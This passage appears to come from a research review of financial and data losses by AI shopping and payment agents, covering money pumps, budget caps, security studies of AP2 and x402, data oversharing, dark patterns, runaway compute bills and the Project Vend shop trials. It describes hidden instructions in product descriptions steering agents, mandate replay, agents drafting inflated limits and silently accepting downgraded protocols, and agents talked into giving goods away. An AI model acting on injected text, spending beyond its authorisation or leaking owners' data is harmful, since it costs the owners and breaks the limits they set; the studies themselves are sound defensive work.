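All three agents spent more with larger budgets, but their choices did not improve. With the largest budget, Gemini bought expensive research in 19.4% of tasks that didn't need it. In a separate set of tasks that did need it, GPT-5.4 bought it in only three of 115 cases, even when its budget was twice the cost. With the smallest budget in the table, Sonnet and Gemini spent more than 90 on average, which suggests that the budget was an instruction rather than an enforced limit.

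These errors come from misjudging what information is worth. They also show why a spending limit written in an agent's instructions can't replace one enforced by its wallet. Raising the cap may increase the owner's spending without improving the results.

### Invented stakes and chosen opponents

A simulation can show how much an agent can lose to a particular opponent, but the average loss in real use also depends on how often the agent meets such opponents. Suppose a practised seller takes an extra 25% of the price whenever it deals with an agent, but the agent meets such a seller in one purchase out of 500. The average loss is then 0.05%, or $0.50 on $1,000 of spending. The experiments do not measure how often agents meet such sellers in real use, because the researchers chose the opponents.

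The opponents that Wang and colleagues trained had the advantage of practising against the same model they would later face. A real seller could partly copy this by buying access to a popular model and practising in private. But it would not know each owner's private instructions, and it would risk its reputation and its account with the card network if customers complained.

The games may have made some tricks easier. Several successful messages were disguised as coming from the software running the test, which is more believable to an agent playing an artificial game than to one buying shoes, although a dishonest shop could pose as a payment system. The agents also had no real money to protect, and it is uncertain whether models are more careful when they do.

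Developers have since released newer models than most of those in these experiments, and Zhu and colleagues chose their models partly because those models still made mistakes. More capable models already bid close to the best strategy in the same auctions, and Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models. These results suggest that losses from inconsistency and misread rules will shrink. Losses from being lied to may be harder to reduce, since GPT-5.2 did worse than Kimi-K2 against an opponent that had practised on it, although the two models started from about the same position.

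### A money pump under a budget cap

None of these experiments offered an agent paid trades around a full preference cycle while a wallet enforced a budget cap. The closest is a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who, according to Andrews, observed that language models' inconsistent rankings make it possible to build money pumps against them. *EcoAgent-Bench* sets budgets but includes no preference cycle. Chawla and colleagues found cycles in tests that did not charge any money.

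Adding a price could change the result. Chawla and colleagues made the models pick one of two options, so even a model with almost no preference had to choose, whereas a shopping agent can refuse a trade and keep what it has. If the agent barely prefers C to A, a $1 fee may be enough to make it refuse, and the cycle then costs its owner nothing.

Memory could matter just as much. Researchers can test consistency by asking about each pair of options separately, but a shopping agent may have a record of its purchases. It could then use the defence described earlier and refuse to buy back what it gave up.

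A direct test would start with a cycle of swaps that a model reliably repeats, then let a seller charge for each swap, with spending capped at $10 in some runs and $100 in others. If the agent loses the full amount under both caps, only the cap is limiting the owner's loss. If it stops after losing $2 in both cases, its own behavior is limiting the loss, and the owner could raise the cap without making this particular loss any larger.

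## Security tests of whether payment limits hold

A spending cap holds in a simulation because the researcher controls both the agent and the money, but a real wallet has to enforce its limit against people who would profit from getting past it. The earlier calculations of how much a money pump can take assumed that the limit holds. Security researchers have tested that assumption for AP2 and similar protocols.

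Suppose a user means to let an agent spend $1,000 in total. The failures that researchers found affect that figure differently.

| What goes wrong | Example | Most the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misspends money within the limit | It buys the wrong products or pays the wrong sellers | $1,000 |
| Somebody uses one authorisation more than once | Two $1,000 purchases go through on approval for one | $2,000, and more with further uses |
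| The limit is wrong before the user signs it | The mandate allows $1,600 | $1,600 |

Only misspending within the limit leaves the $1,000 loss bound intact.

### A catalogue of 48 threats

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2. They divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts, and described five ways a company might build the system, such as placing a marketplace between the agent and many small sellers. They then asked who could attack each design, at what point, with what access and for what purpose.

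The researchers ranked the threats by averaging a standard severity score with a score for how much an agent's own features, such as autonomy and memory, make the problem worse. They reduced the result by 3% because they were assessing demonstrations rather than attacks seen in real use. Eight threats scored at least 7 out of 10, which counts as high, in at least one design. One person assigned these scores. Eight others then rated samples from a set of 25 threats, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases.

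No complete public AP2 deployment existed at the time, so Aviv and colleagues built their own test system. They demonstrated five attacks on it that together covered all eight high-rated threats. The signatures stayed valid even when a purchase no longer matched what the user wanted, because a signature protects the final text of a mandate but not the product descriptions, price quotes and messages the agent relied on to draft it.

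A high rating doesn't mean that an attack can break a spending limit. Repeated use of a mandate can break one, but it received a medium rating of 6.3 to 6.7, while misleading an agent before it drafts a mandate scored 7.2. Repeated use had the higher standard severity score, 8.9 against 8.3, but its final rating was lower because it depends less on the features of AI agents. An owner who cares mainly about the budget cap therefore can't rely on the ratings alone to decide which attacks to address first.

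Two earlier studies tested version 0.1 of AP2, which focused on purchases that the user approves at checkout. Purchases made in the user's absence were planned for later. Version 0.2 added them, along with defences against repeated use of a mandate. Google's example is an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale. Not all of the earlier results apply to version 0.2, but users now also have to rely on limits for purchases where they would previously have seen the cart.

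### Money misdirected within the limit

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether a seller could sway an agent by hiding instructions in a product description. They built a version 0.1 shopping agent on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without hidden instructions, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. When the instructions were added, it put the seller's product first in all ten trials, and in six of those the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

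The experiment measured rankings and not money lost. A user who has to approve the cart might notice the wrong shoes and refuse to pay. If the user is absent and has signed a $1,000 budget that any shoe shop can draw on, the seller could take all $1,000, though no more. A mandate that listed acceptable products would have stopped any purchase of a shoe that wasn't on the list. (The agent also revealed other customers' data in some trials, which no budget would count.)

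In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) demonstrated five attacks on x402, which lets a program pay for an online service in digital currency as part of an ordinary web request. They used simulated networks, a public test network and live services. In some outcomes the seller went unpaid, and in others the buyer paid for a service it didn't receive. A budget would still cap the buyer's loss if the wallet counted payments for services that never arrived.

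The choice of limit can also change how much money goes to the wrong recipients, even when the total budget is the same. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay a batch of bills. In a version of its example adapted to a $1,000 budget, a company's agent has to make one payment of $400 and three of $200. The company approves an alternative recipient for each payment in case of a late correction, and expects at most one correction. A compromised agent can then pay approved recipients who aren't supposed to receive anything this time.

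Suppose the $400 payment is the one that needs correcting, but the wallet can't yet verify this. If the wallet limits payments to alternative recipients to $400 in total, enough for any single correction, the agent can misdirect $800 by sending $400 to the old recipient and redirecting two of the $200 payments. If the wallet instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the agent can redirect just one $200 payment, and the misdirected total falls to $600.

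Zheng and colleagues prove that no other rule has a smaller worst case unless it blocks some legitimate payments or the wallet learns in time which correction is real. The improvement was modest on the payment data they tried, a reduction of 2.7% to 16.9%. The agent never spends more than $1,000 under either rule.

### One authorisation, several payments

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied replay, the reuse of an authorisation that has already served its purpose. Replay can happen without a thief, such as when an agent tries again after receiving no answer, several copies of an agent work at once, or a developer reruns old requests while looking for a bug. The researchers, who work at eBay, simulated a payment service and compared four sets of checks.

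| What the service checks | Same payment submitted again | Mandate redirected to another task or shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry date | Gets through | Gets through |
| These, plus whether anyone has used the mandate | Blocked | Gets through |
| These, plus whether the task, agent and shop match | Gets through | Blocked |
| All of the above | Blocked | Blocked |

Checking only the signature and expiry date stopped none of the attacks, but this was nearly certain in advance because the attacks used valid, unexpired mandates. The comparison is more useful for showing that neither extra check can replace the other. Both are also fast, with the full set of checks taking about 3.8 milliseconds per payment at 10,000 payments a second.

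Version 0.2 of AP2 makes redirection much harder because it ties each payment to one checkout and each advance mandate to one agent's key. But the agent can still sign overlapping purchases, which payment companies may reject but don't have to. Aviv and colleagues therefore still list replay among the threats to version 0.2.

The researchers also demonstrated that an attacker can bypass the new protections altogether by steering a badly configured agent towards a service that supports only version 0.1. The agent then accepts the older rules without telling anyone. Refusing to continue would preserve the protections, but the agent could not complete the purchase.

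The effect of replay on a $1,000 limit depends on what the user signed. If the mandate allows one purchase of up to $1,000 and the agent uses it at five shops, the user can lose $5,000. If the user signed a $1,000 budget and the wallet counts every payment, replay can't push the total over the limit. A $400 payment could go through twice, but the wallet would refuse a third because it would bring the total to $1,200. Replay can break a budget cap only if the wallet counts some payments late or not at all.

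Such failures are hard to find by testing each company separately. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2, x402 and two other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a given rule or proves that none exists. They tested, for example, whether one authorisation could produce several payments and whether spending stayed within budget. Their 86 checks reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and revealed 40 new inconsistencies. They found that steps that are each valid alone can combine into a payment the user never authorised. For each violation they kept, they added the missing rule to the model and checked that the intended property then held.

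### A wrong limit with a valid signature

A wallet can enforce every signed limit and still let the agent spend more than the user wanted. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50, but the merchant's terms suggest that the agent may need some leeway at checkout. The draft mandate allows $80 and doesn't restrict who may receive the money. The part of the agent that should compare the draft with the user's request doesn't flag the differences, because a software update has made its check too lenient.

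The user sees the higher limit on the approval screen, described as room for checkout costs, and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. Every later check passes because $80 is within the signed limit.

The same increase would turn a $1,000 budget into $1,600. An accurate running total wouldn't help, because the wallet would check it against the wrong limit. Omitting the budget from a mandate for repeated purchases could do even more damage, since nothing would then cap the total.

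This failure is hard for an approval screen to prevent, because the screen in the demonstration didn't hide the $80 and the user accepted a misleading reason for it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject any maximum above the limit the user set. To reject such a maximum, the screen has to get the user's limit from a source other than the agent. The simplest way would be for users to type $1,000 into a field on the approval screen that the agent can't edit. This would protect them even if they didn't read the rest of the screen carefully.

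### Keeping a $1,000 cap true

A cumulative cap holds only if each finished authorisation can be used just once. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements allow several purchases under an open mandate, as long as every cumulative limit is still met. The service must keep records of past payments for as long as the mandate lasts, so a December budget needs records that last until the end of December. Lan and colleagues' system keeps each record for 60 seconds, which is enough when the authorisation expires just as quickly.

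Every payment also has to count towards one shared total, but software can accept a mandate without enforcing this. According to its documentation, FARIGATE's software for verifying AP2 mandates records budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce those that depend on earlier payments. A user could sign a $1,000 budget and the software could verify the signature, but a payment that took the total to $1,100 would still go through unless another company refused it.

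Each company that approves a payment must do its own checks. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, the payment companies trusted a fraud-risk score and a record of an identity check that both came from the agent. A fraudster in control of the agent could therefore claim that the identity check had already taken place, and the companies would skip it. The companies must also consult the same record of spending, and each must be willing to refuse a payment. If they kept separate totals, the agent could spend up to the cap with each of them.

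The approval screen must also show the user the limits they are about to sign, as the camera example illustrates. If the screen showed a $1,000 limit but the signed text set it at $1,600, the other safeguards would enforce $1,600.

Several organisations have to cooperate to meet these conditions. A wallet company can count payments but can't control another company's approval screen, and neither company can make a developer keep the agent's signing key out of the model's reach. In *SoK*, a survey of seven agent payment and commerce protocols, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that security requires coordinated controls, from the language model to identity systems and regulation.

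### What a successful attack shows

A loss bound is a claim about every possible case, so one working attack disproves it for the system under test. The attack doesn't show how often the same thing would happen to real shoppers. Aviv and colleagues caution that the failures they found on their test system may not appear in the same form in other companies' products. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the agent and don't estimate how often this happens.

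The success rates in these experiments are rough estimates. Debi and colleagues' attack worked in all ten trials, but an attack that works 74% of the time would do that in about one of every 20 such experiments. The trials also used only one shopping request and one model, which is now old. A newer model might ignore the hidden text more often, or a seller who practised might find more persuasive wording.

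An owner learns less from a failed attack than from a successful one, because another attacker might try something different. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner to look for weaknesses in AP2 systems and tried it on 18 threats in their own test system. It found 14 and missed the other four in every run. Jiang and colleagues' proofs can cover every sequence of messages in a model, but a real wallet may not follow the model.

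We don't know how common these failures are, so we can't say how much they cost owners on average. If a double payment costs someone $1,000, the obvious remedy is a wallet that counts payments correctly, which works whatever the agent's preferences are. If an agent buys from a seller because of a hidden instruction, the developer has a reason to make the agent harder to fool, but coherent preferences wouldn't protect it, as with the false claims in the bargaining games.

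The exception is an agent already caught in a money pump. It will keep paying for swaps until the budget runs out, so if the wallet stops adding its payments to the running total, it could lose far more than $1,000 even if no one attacks the wallet. Its owner could stop the losses by repairing either the wallet or the agent's preferences.

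## Losses of data, compute, time and rights that payment limits do not count

Even a wallet that totals every payment correctly counts only money. A seller who can't get more money from an agent because its budget is small or nearly used up can ask for something else, such as data or compute. In Gustafsson's account of money pumps, the payment can be anything the agent would rather keep.

### A pump that takes personal details

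Suppose the shopping agent still prefers headphones A to B, B to C and C to A. Its owner has given it a $100 budget and access to their email and address book. The seller charges no money for swaps but requires one more entry in a customer profile each time.

| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Detail disclosed | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Phone number | $100 |
| 2 | C | B | Date of birth | $100 |
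| 3 | B | A | Employer | $100 |

The agent accepts each swap as long as it values getting the better pair more than keeping the detail private. It ends up with the headphones it started with, and the seller has three facts about the owner. The wallet could not block any of the swaps because none involved a payment.

A seller gains nothing by asking for the same phone number twice, so an agent with access to *k* personal details can make at most *k* swaps with one seller. But the agent still has the phone number after disclosing it and can swap it again with the next seller, so *m* sellers can each collect all *k* details. Connecting another account, such as a calendar, raises *k* regardless of the budget. A refund can't undo the loss, because the owner can't confirm that the seller deleted the details.

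The same cycle works with other kinds of payment.

| What each swap costs | After three swaps |
|---|---|
| Something the owner already has, such as a case, a cable or a charger | The owner has A without its accessories |
| A 12-month membership, free today and $10 a month from next month | The owner has agreed to pay $360 |
| A right, such as the warranty or the right to return the product | The owner has A with fewer rights |
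| Permission to read the owner's email, calendar or contacts | The seller can read all three, including future messages |
| A five-star review in the owner's name | The owner has publicly endorsed a shop three times |
| Twenty minutes of the owner's time to post back the old pair | The owner has lost an hour |

None of these swaps counts against a budget cap when it happens. The memberships would count later if the seller charges them to the same mandate. With a $100 budget, the wallet would pay $30 a month for three months and refuse the fourth payment. But refusing a payment doesn't cancel the contract, so the seller could still claim the remaining $270.

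Approval rules can also turn a loss of money into a loss of time. If an owner takes one minute to reject each $1 swap in a money pump and values their time at $30 an hour, rejecting 50 swaps uses $25 worth of time to save $50. At two minutes per rejection, the time used is worth as much as the money saved.

### The currency of a loss

Whether an agent looks exploitable can depend on the unit used to measure its losses. Schervish and colleagues defined the rate of incoherence as the agent's sure loss divided by the amount it puts up. In the first pump above, the rate is zero in dollars but 100% in personal details, because the seller returns none of them.

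An owner who converts every loss to dollars to set one cap needs an exchange rate, and that rate can depend on circumstances. For example, an owner may be equally likely to be busy or free on the day of a delivery, and value a minute at $1 when busy and $0.25 when free. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane have shown that in such cases the currency in which people settle a loss can change how decisions rank.

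| | Time lost on a busy day | Time lost on a free day | Average loss in minutes | Average loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop X | 30 minutes | None | 15 | $15 |
| Shop Y | None | 40 minutes | 20 | $5 |

An agent that minimises minutes chooses X, while one that minimises dollars chooses Y. If a minute were always worth the same amount, both would choose X.

The dollar value of personal details is even less stable, because it depends on what the stranger receiving them already knows. A postcode shared by 10,000 people doesn't identify anyone by itself, but combined with a full date of birth it will often match only one person. A limit that counted each detail as a $1 loss would therefore undercount the loss from revealing the second one.

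*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes separate budgets for model usage, web searches, rounds of work, running time and money, which avoids the need for exchange rates between them. The agent has to stop when it exhausts any one budget. The drawback is that the limit on losses is a list instead of a single number. An agent could lose nearly all of every budget before it stopped, and the owner would have to judge whether that combination was acceptable.

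### What shopping agents disclose

Agents give away details their owners meant to keep, even without a preference cycle. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on mock websites for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. In the returns task, the user supplies the item, the purchase date and the reason for the return. If the form requires other details, such as an order number, the agent can leave the field blank or search the user's account. While searching, it may read payment records and other customer data, and then enter some of this data in optional fields.

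The wording of a form alone can make an agent disclose more information. Cheong and colleagues compared a plain returns form with one that described extra information as helpful, for example because it might reduce follow-up questions. Neither form contained hidden instructions. The disclosure score below covers completed returns and averages two figures: the share of sensitive categories the agent disclosed, and the same share weighted by how sensitive each category was.

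| Model | Score with plain form | Score with persuasive form | Returns completed with persuasive form, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 91.9% | 10 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 85.8% | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24.0% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The zeros for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.4 Mini are weak evidence of discretion, since those models completed only three returns between them. Cheong and colleagues report an average unauthorised disclosure rate of about 37% across all tasks and agents. Some of the details belonged to other people, such as members of the user's household.

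Agents also reveal information by clicking. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay sites. The instructions mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. For example, a request for glucose test strips mentioned that the user had recently divorced. Clicking on a "Divorce Party" product reveals the divorce to Amazon as surely as typing it would. On Amazon, one agent built on GPT-4o directly disclosed irrelevant facts 905 times through its actions and 182 times through text. These are older models, and another language model did part of the counting, but the gap is large. A filter that checks only typed text would miss most of these disclosures.

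In a small test with 13 invented users, Roh and colleagues instructed the agent not to use irrelevant information, and the rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked much better, and in most settings the agent also completed at least as many tasks as before. This resembles Fireblocks' advice to keep little money in an agent's account, since both limit losses by limiting what the agent receives.

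### Unwanted extras and subscriptions

An agent can agree to a subscription by failing to untick a box. The pre-ticked box is a dark pattern, a page design that misleads or pressures people into choices they didn't intend. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 review in which the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, so agents are likely to meet them often. A budget cap limits the financial loss, but not the other effects that *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) lists for the patterns it tested, which are invasion of privacy, psychological harm and reduced autonomy.

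In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to 55 real consumer websites and compared how five agents and 29 people handled them. Both groups avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided several cruder tricks, such as shaming a customer who declines an offer, more than 85% of the time. The study groups hidden subscriptions with hidden costs, so it gives no separate rate for unwanted subscriptions. People did about as badly as agents, so an owner who took over the shopping might end up with the same subscriptions.

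Extra items can also appear in the cart without any action by the agent. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added unrequested items, such as a donation, to the carts of five agents, and in other tests raised the total to 120% of the correct price. The agents were particularly vulnerable to these changes. Even when told to reject unrequested memberships, donations and warranties and to stop if the total looked wrong, GPT-5.1 consistently missed the inflated totals.

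A spending limit catches an add-on only if the add-on takes the payment over the limit. If an owner allows $60 for a $45 pair of headphones, a total of $54 with add-ons passes. So does a free trial that renews at $15 a month, because it adds nothing to the initial payment. A rule against recurring charges would be more useful here than a lower cap.

### When an unpriced loss creates pressure

An owner will replace an agent over a loss only if they notice the loss, trace it to the agent and are able to switch. Suppose 90% of owners notice an unexpected charge, 80% of those trace it to the agent, and half of those can switch. Then 36% of owners leave. If the agent leaks phone numbers instead, perhaps 10% of owners notice more nuisance calls, 5% of those suspect the agent, and half of those can switch. Then only 0.25% leave, even if the calls bother owners more than the charge would have.

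Tracing a leak is hard because many companies may already have the leaked phone number. Switching agents also helps less than it does after a bad payment, since it doesn't recover the data and the new agent will need access to the same accounts. The people in the owner's address book have even less influence, because they never chose the agent and can't replace it.

Owners can also fail to notice that an agent bought the wrong product. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine mock marketplaces where exactly one product best met each user's request. Agents bought that product 78.6% of the time on neutral sites, but only 17.3% of the time when the same sites, with the same products and prices, used sponsored placement, urgent messages and other common sales techniques. In 50 attempts on a site that used these techniques and listed 2,112 laptops and other goods, GPT-5.6-Sol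 never looked beyond the first of 88 pages, and each time it bought a product that met the user's firm requirements but was not the best. An owner who receives an adequate laptop within budget has little reason to suspect that a better one was available.

Developers can notice such losses when owners can't, because they can test an agent on a site where they know the right answer. Li and colleagues wrote a procedure that makes the agent settle on the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. Using this procedure, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in the large catalogue 80% of the time. Pressure to improve agents may therefore come from benchmarks, although developers have to decide which losses are worth testing for.

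### Computing bills

Computing costs are easier to notice because they appear on a bill, but the bill often comes from a different company than the one that enforces the spending mandate. Developers usually pay for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A shopping agent uses tokens whenever it reads a page or considers an offer, so even a swap in which no money changes hands adds to the bill.

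The cost can grow faster than the number of swaps. Suppose each swap adds 1,000 tokens to the agent's history, and the agent rereads the whole history before the next one. After *n* swaps it has read

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. At $2 per million tokens, 100 swaps cost about $10 and 1,000 swaps cost about $1,000. The seller receives none of this money, but the owner or the agent's provider still has to pay it.

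Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team had set no budget and no rule for when to stop, and it discovered the problem when it received a bill for $47,000. A cap of $100 a day would have limited the bill to $1,100.

Khan catalogued 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their expected computing costs between 2023 and 2026. He searched the public bug reports of 21 software projects for building agents, using terms such as "runaway", "budget" and "infinite loop". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates, and 63 of those were overruns that users had reported. The rest were mostly requests for spending limits or developers' admissions that their software lacked them. A second person classified the entries independently and agreed with him 89% of the time.

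| Main cause | Entries, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts after a failure | 27 |
| Costs that the software did not report properly | 22 |
| Text that kept accumulating in the agent's history | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Agents delegating work to other agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The two raters agreed only moderately about causes, so these counts are approximate. The largest loss, about $2,150, made up most of the money lost in the catalogue. Another user spent $235 in four days. None of the listed causes is a preference cycle, although such a cycle could be hard to recognise in a bug report about an agent that kept repeating itself.

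The catalogue can't show how often overruns happen. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of such problems, and nobody counted the runs that went well. The catalogue would also miss losses that companies handled privately or that happened in closed commercial products. He also checked 20 popular projects without first searching for budget problems and found relevant reports in 12. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but we can't calculate how often it happens per use without knowing how many times each project was used.

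The bug reports show that developers sometimes released a fix within a day or two after somebody noticed a loss. But Khan found no case in which they prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, and his 110 entries include 55 unfixed bugs and 27 fixed ones. Even a visible loss with a known cause may therefore put only weak pressure on developers.

### Why a computing cap can overshoot

A shop states its price before the agent pays, but the length of a language model's answer isn't fixed until the model finishes it. According to Ye and Tan, model providers report total usage only when a call ends. A monitor that checks the total between calls can therefore prevent the next call but not shorten the current one. In one of their trials, the monitor stopped an agent with a 40,000-token budget after it had used 56,000.

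If calls happen one at a time and *c* is the most that any call can use, a cap of *B* that the software checks between calls guarantees only

total used < *B* + *c*

Limiting the number of calls is more exact, because software can count a call before it starts, but it doesn't determine what the calls cost. In Khan's tests, agents with limits on steps or turns spent up to 1,395% of the intended amount. The sums were tiny, since the intended amount was about half a cent, but the ratio shows that the number of calls can be a very poor measure of their cost.

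Caps can still greatly reduce token use. Ye and Tan gave pairs of agents 70 programming problems, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and once with no token budget and up to six rounds. The tighter limits reduced average usage by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems under the tighter limits and 60.0% under the looser ones. This difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real decline.

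### Reserving tokens before each call

Under a stricter method, the software sets aside the most a call could cost before making it. It can count the tokens in the request, and the developer can limit the length of the answer. If the remaining budget doesn't cover the request plus the longest permitted answer, the software blocks the call. Otherwise it makes the call, deducts the actual cost and releases the rest of the reserved money.

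Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, used this method in November 2026 to defend against attackers who try to waste an agent's tokens. Such an attacker might fill a document with useless text or return false errors so that the agent keeps trying. The defence works as follows:

1. Trusted software divides a task into subtasks and gives each one a token budget, based on what similar work normally needs.
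2. A gateway between the agent and the model reserves the maximum cost of every call.
3. A subtask receives its budget only once. Restarting it or giving it a new name does not renew the budget.
4. An interrupted subtask can draw on a shared recovery fund, which nobody can refill during the task.

The single-use budgets prevent the mistake in Dakota's earlier design, where replacing a mandate erased the record of what the agent had already spent. Chen and colleagues tested the defence on customer-service tasks using a Qwen model. The table shows the results at each attack's highest intensity.

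| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the agent's history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 percentage points lower |
| One extremely long result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence barely changed token use or task success when there was no attack. It helped most against a single huge result and least against repeated errors, but the attackers sent at most four false errors per task, so there was less waste to prevent.

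The gateway also checks for repeated actions that achieve nothing. A preference cycle might escape this check at first, because every swap changes which headphones the agent has. The software would have to detect that the third swap returned the agent to the headphones it started with. Even if the check missed the cycle, the token budget would eventually stop the agent.

The guarantee assumes that the gateway is secure and that the model provider enforces the limit on each answer. Khan warns that the second assumption fails for some reasoning models, because their providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the answer limit doesn't cover. Reserving the maximum also ties up money. Khan's default settings reserve four to six times the actual cost, so an agent with $5 left might be unable to make a call that would cost $1.

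### Which losses software can meter

Tokens are easy to meter because they have a unit and every call can pass through one gateway. Other resources lack one or both of these features.

| Resource | What software can limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Tokens, calls and running time | Hidden reasoning that the provider bills separately |
| Personal data in forms | The fields an agent may fill in | What a site infers from clicks |
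| Subscriptions and contracts | Recurring payments and the number of agreements | Terms that cost nothing at first |
| Account permissions | Which data a company may read, and for how long | Copies it has already made |
| Goods already owned | Which items the agent may give away | What those items are worth to the owner |
| Owner's time | Requests for approval | Errands and the work of correcting mistakes |
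| Reputation | Reviews, messages and returns | What other people conclude from them |
| Quality of purchases | Minimum requirements | Better products the agent never found |

For personal data, a list of the details an agent may disclose is more useful than a limit on how many, since an owner would rather disclose ten shoe sizes than one password. Cheong and colleagues tested such a list with a program that checks each field just before the agent submits a form and removes anything the task doesn't require. The program prevented more than 96% of unauthorised disclosures without further reducing task success. When they put similar restrictions in the agent's instructions instead, the agent completed only 30% of tasks and disclosed too much in 77% of those it completed.

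The program's success depended on knowing what each task required, which Cheong and colleagues worked out in advance from an honest version of each form. A real shop could mark every field as mandatory, and a program that relied on the form would then release everything. The owner or a trusted company would therefore have to write the list of allowed fields. If it included only a name and a delivery address, the seller in the first pump example would get neither the phone number nor the date of birth, however many swaps it offered.

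Limiting the number of swaps would help whatever the seller asks for in return. An agent can do this by remembering what it gave up and refusing to buy it back, as in the earlier example. With three pairs of headphones, it would lose at most two personal details, two accessories or 40 minutes of its owner's time. A wallet can't enforce this rule on swaps that involve no payment, so the developer would have to build it into the agent or the software that controls its browser.

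## Records from deployed agents and from people who approve their actions

A few companies have let AI agents handle real money and published what happened, including which limits applied and what the owners did after a loss. Other records show how carefully people check an agent's requests before approving them, which matters because an inattentive approver can't stop a money pump. None of the losses described here came from a full preference cycle, so they are better evidence about guardrails and owners than about money pumps.

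### The office shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked on the project with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI-run businesses. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

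Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a shop run by an AI agent lost money. The steepest loss came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. A budget cap would at least limit how much stock such an agent can buy and then give away.

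One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed this was a good point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The agent could describe its mistake, but detecting an inconsistency is only one of four conditions for self-correction that AI Impacts listed.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a real vending business, but it kept the shop open for a second phase. Its December report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes newer models, better research tools and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, and it still could not pay for anything without going through a person.

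The business largely stopped having weeks with losses, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. But it made several changes at once and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

Anthropic also added an AI manager to approve or refuse the shopkeeper agent's financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and, as one would expect, Anthropic found that it shared many of the same blind spots.

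### Seventy journalists and a $1,000 balance

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the agent on less friendly customers. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in the paper's newsroom. The agent started with $1,000, and in the first version a reporter had to approve every purchase.

Nearly 70 journalists could message the agent. After one of them sent it more than 140 messages, it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist told the agent that it had broken an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper later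 returned the PlayStation.

The approval rule evidently didn't stop the PlayStation purchase, but the reporter who approved orders was running an experiment and had good reason to let a strange one through. The starting balance didn't prevent a loss of more than $1,000, so it did not reliably limit losses.

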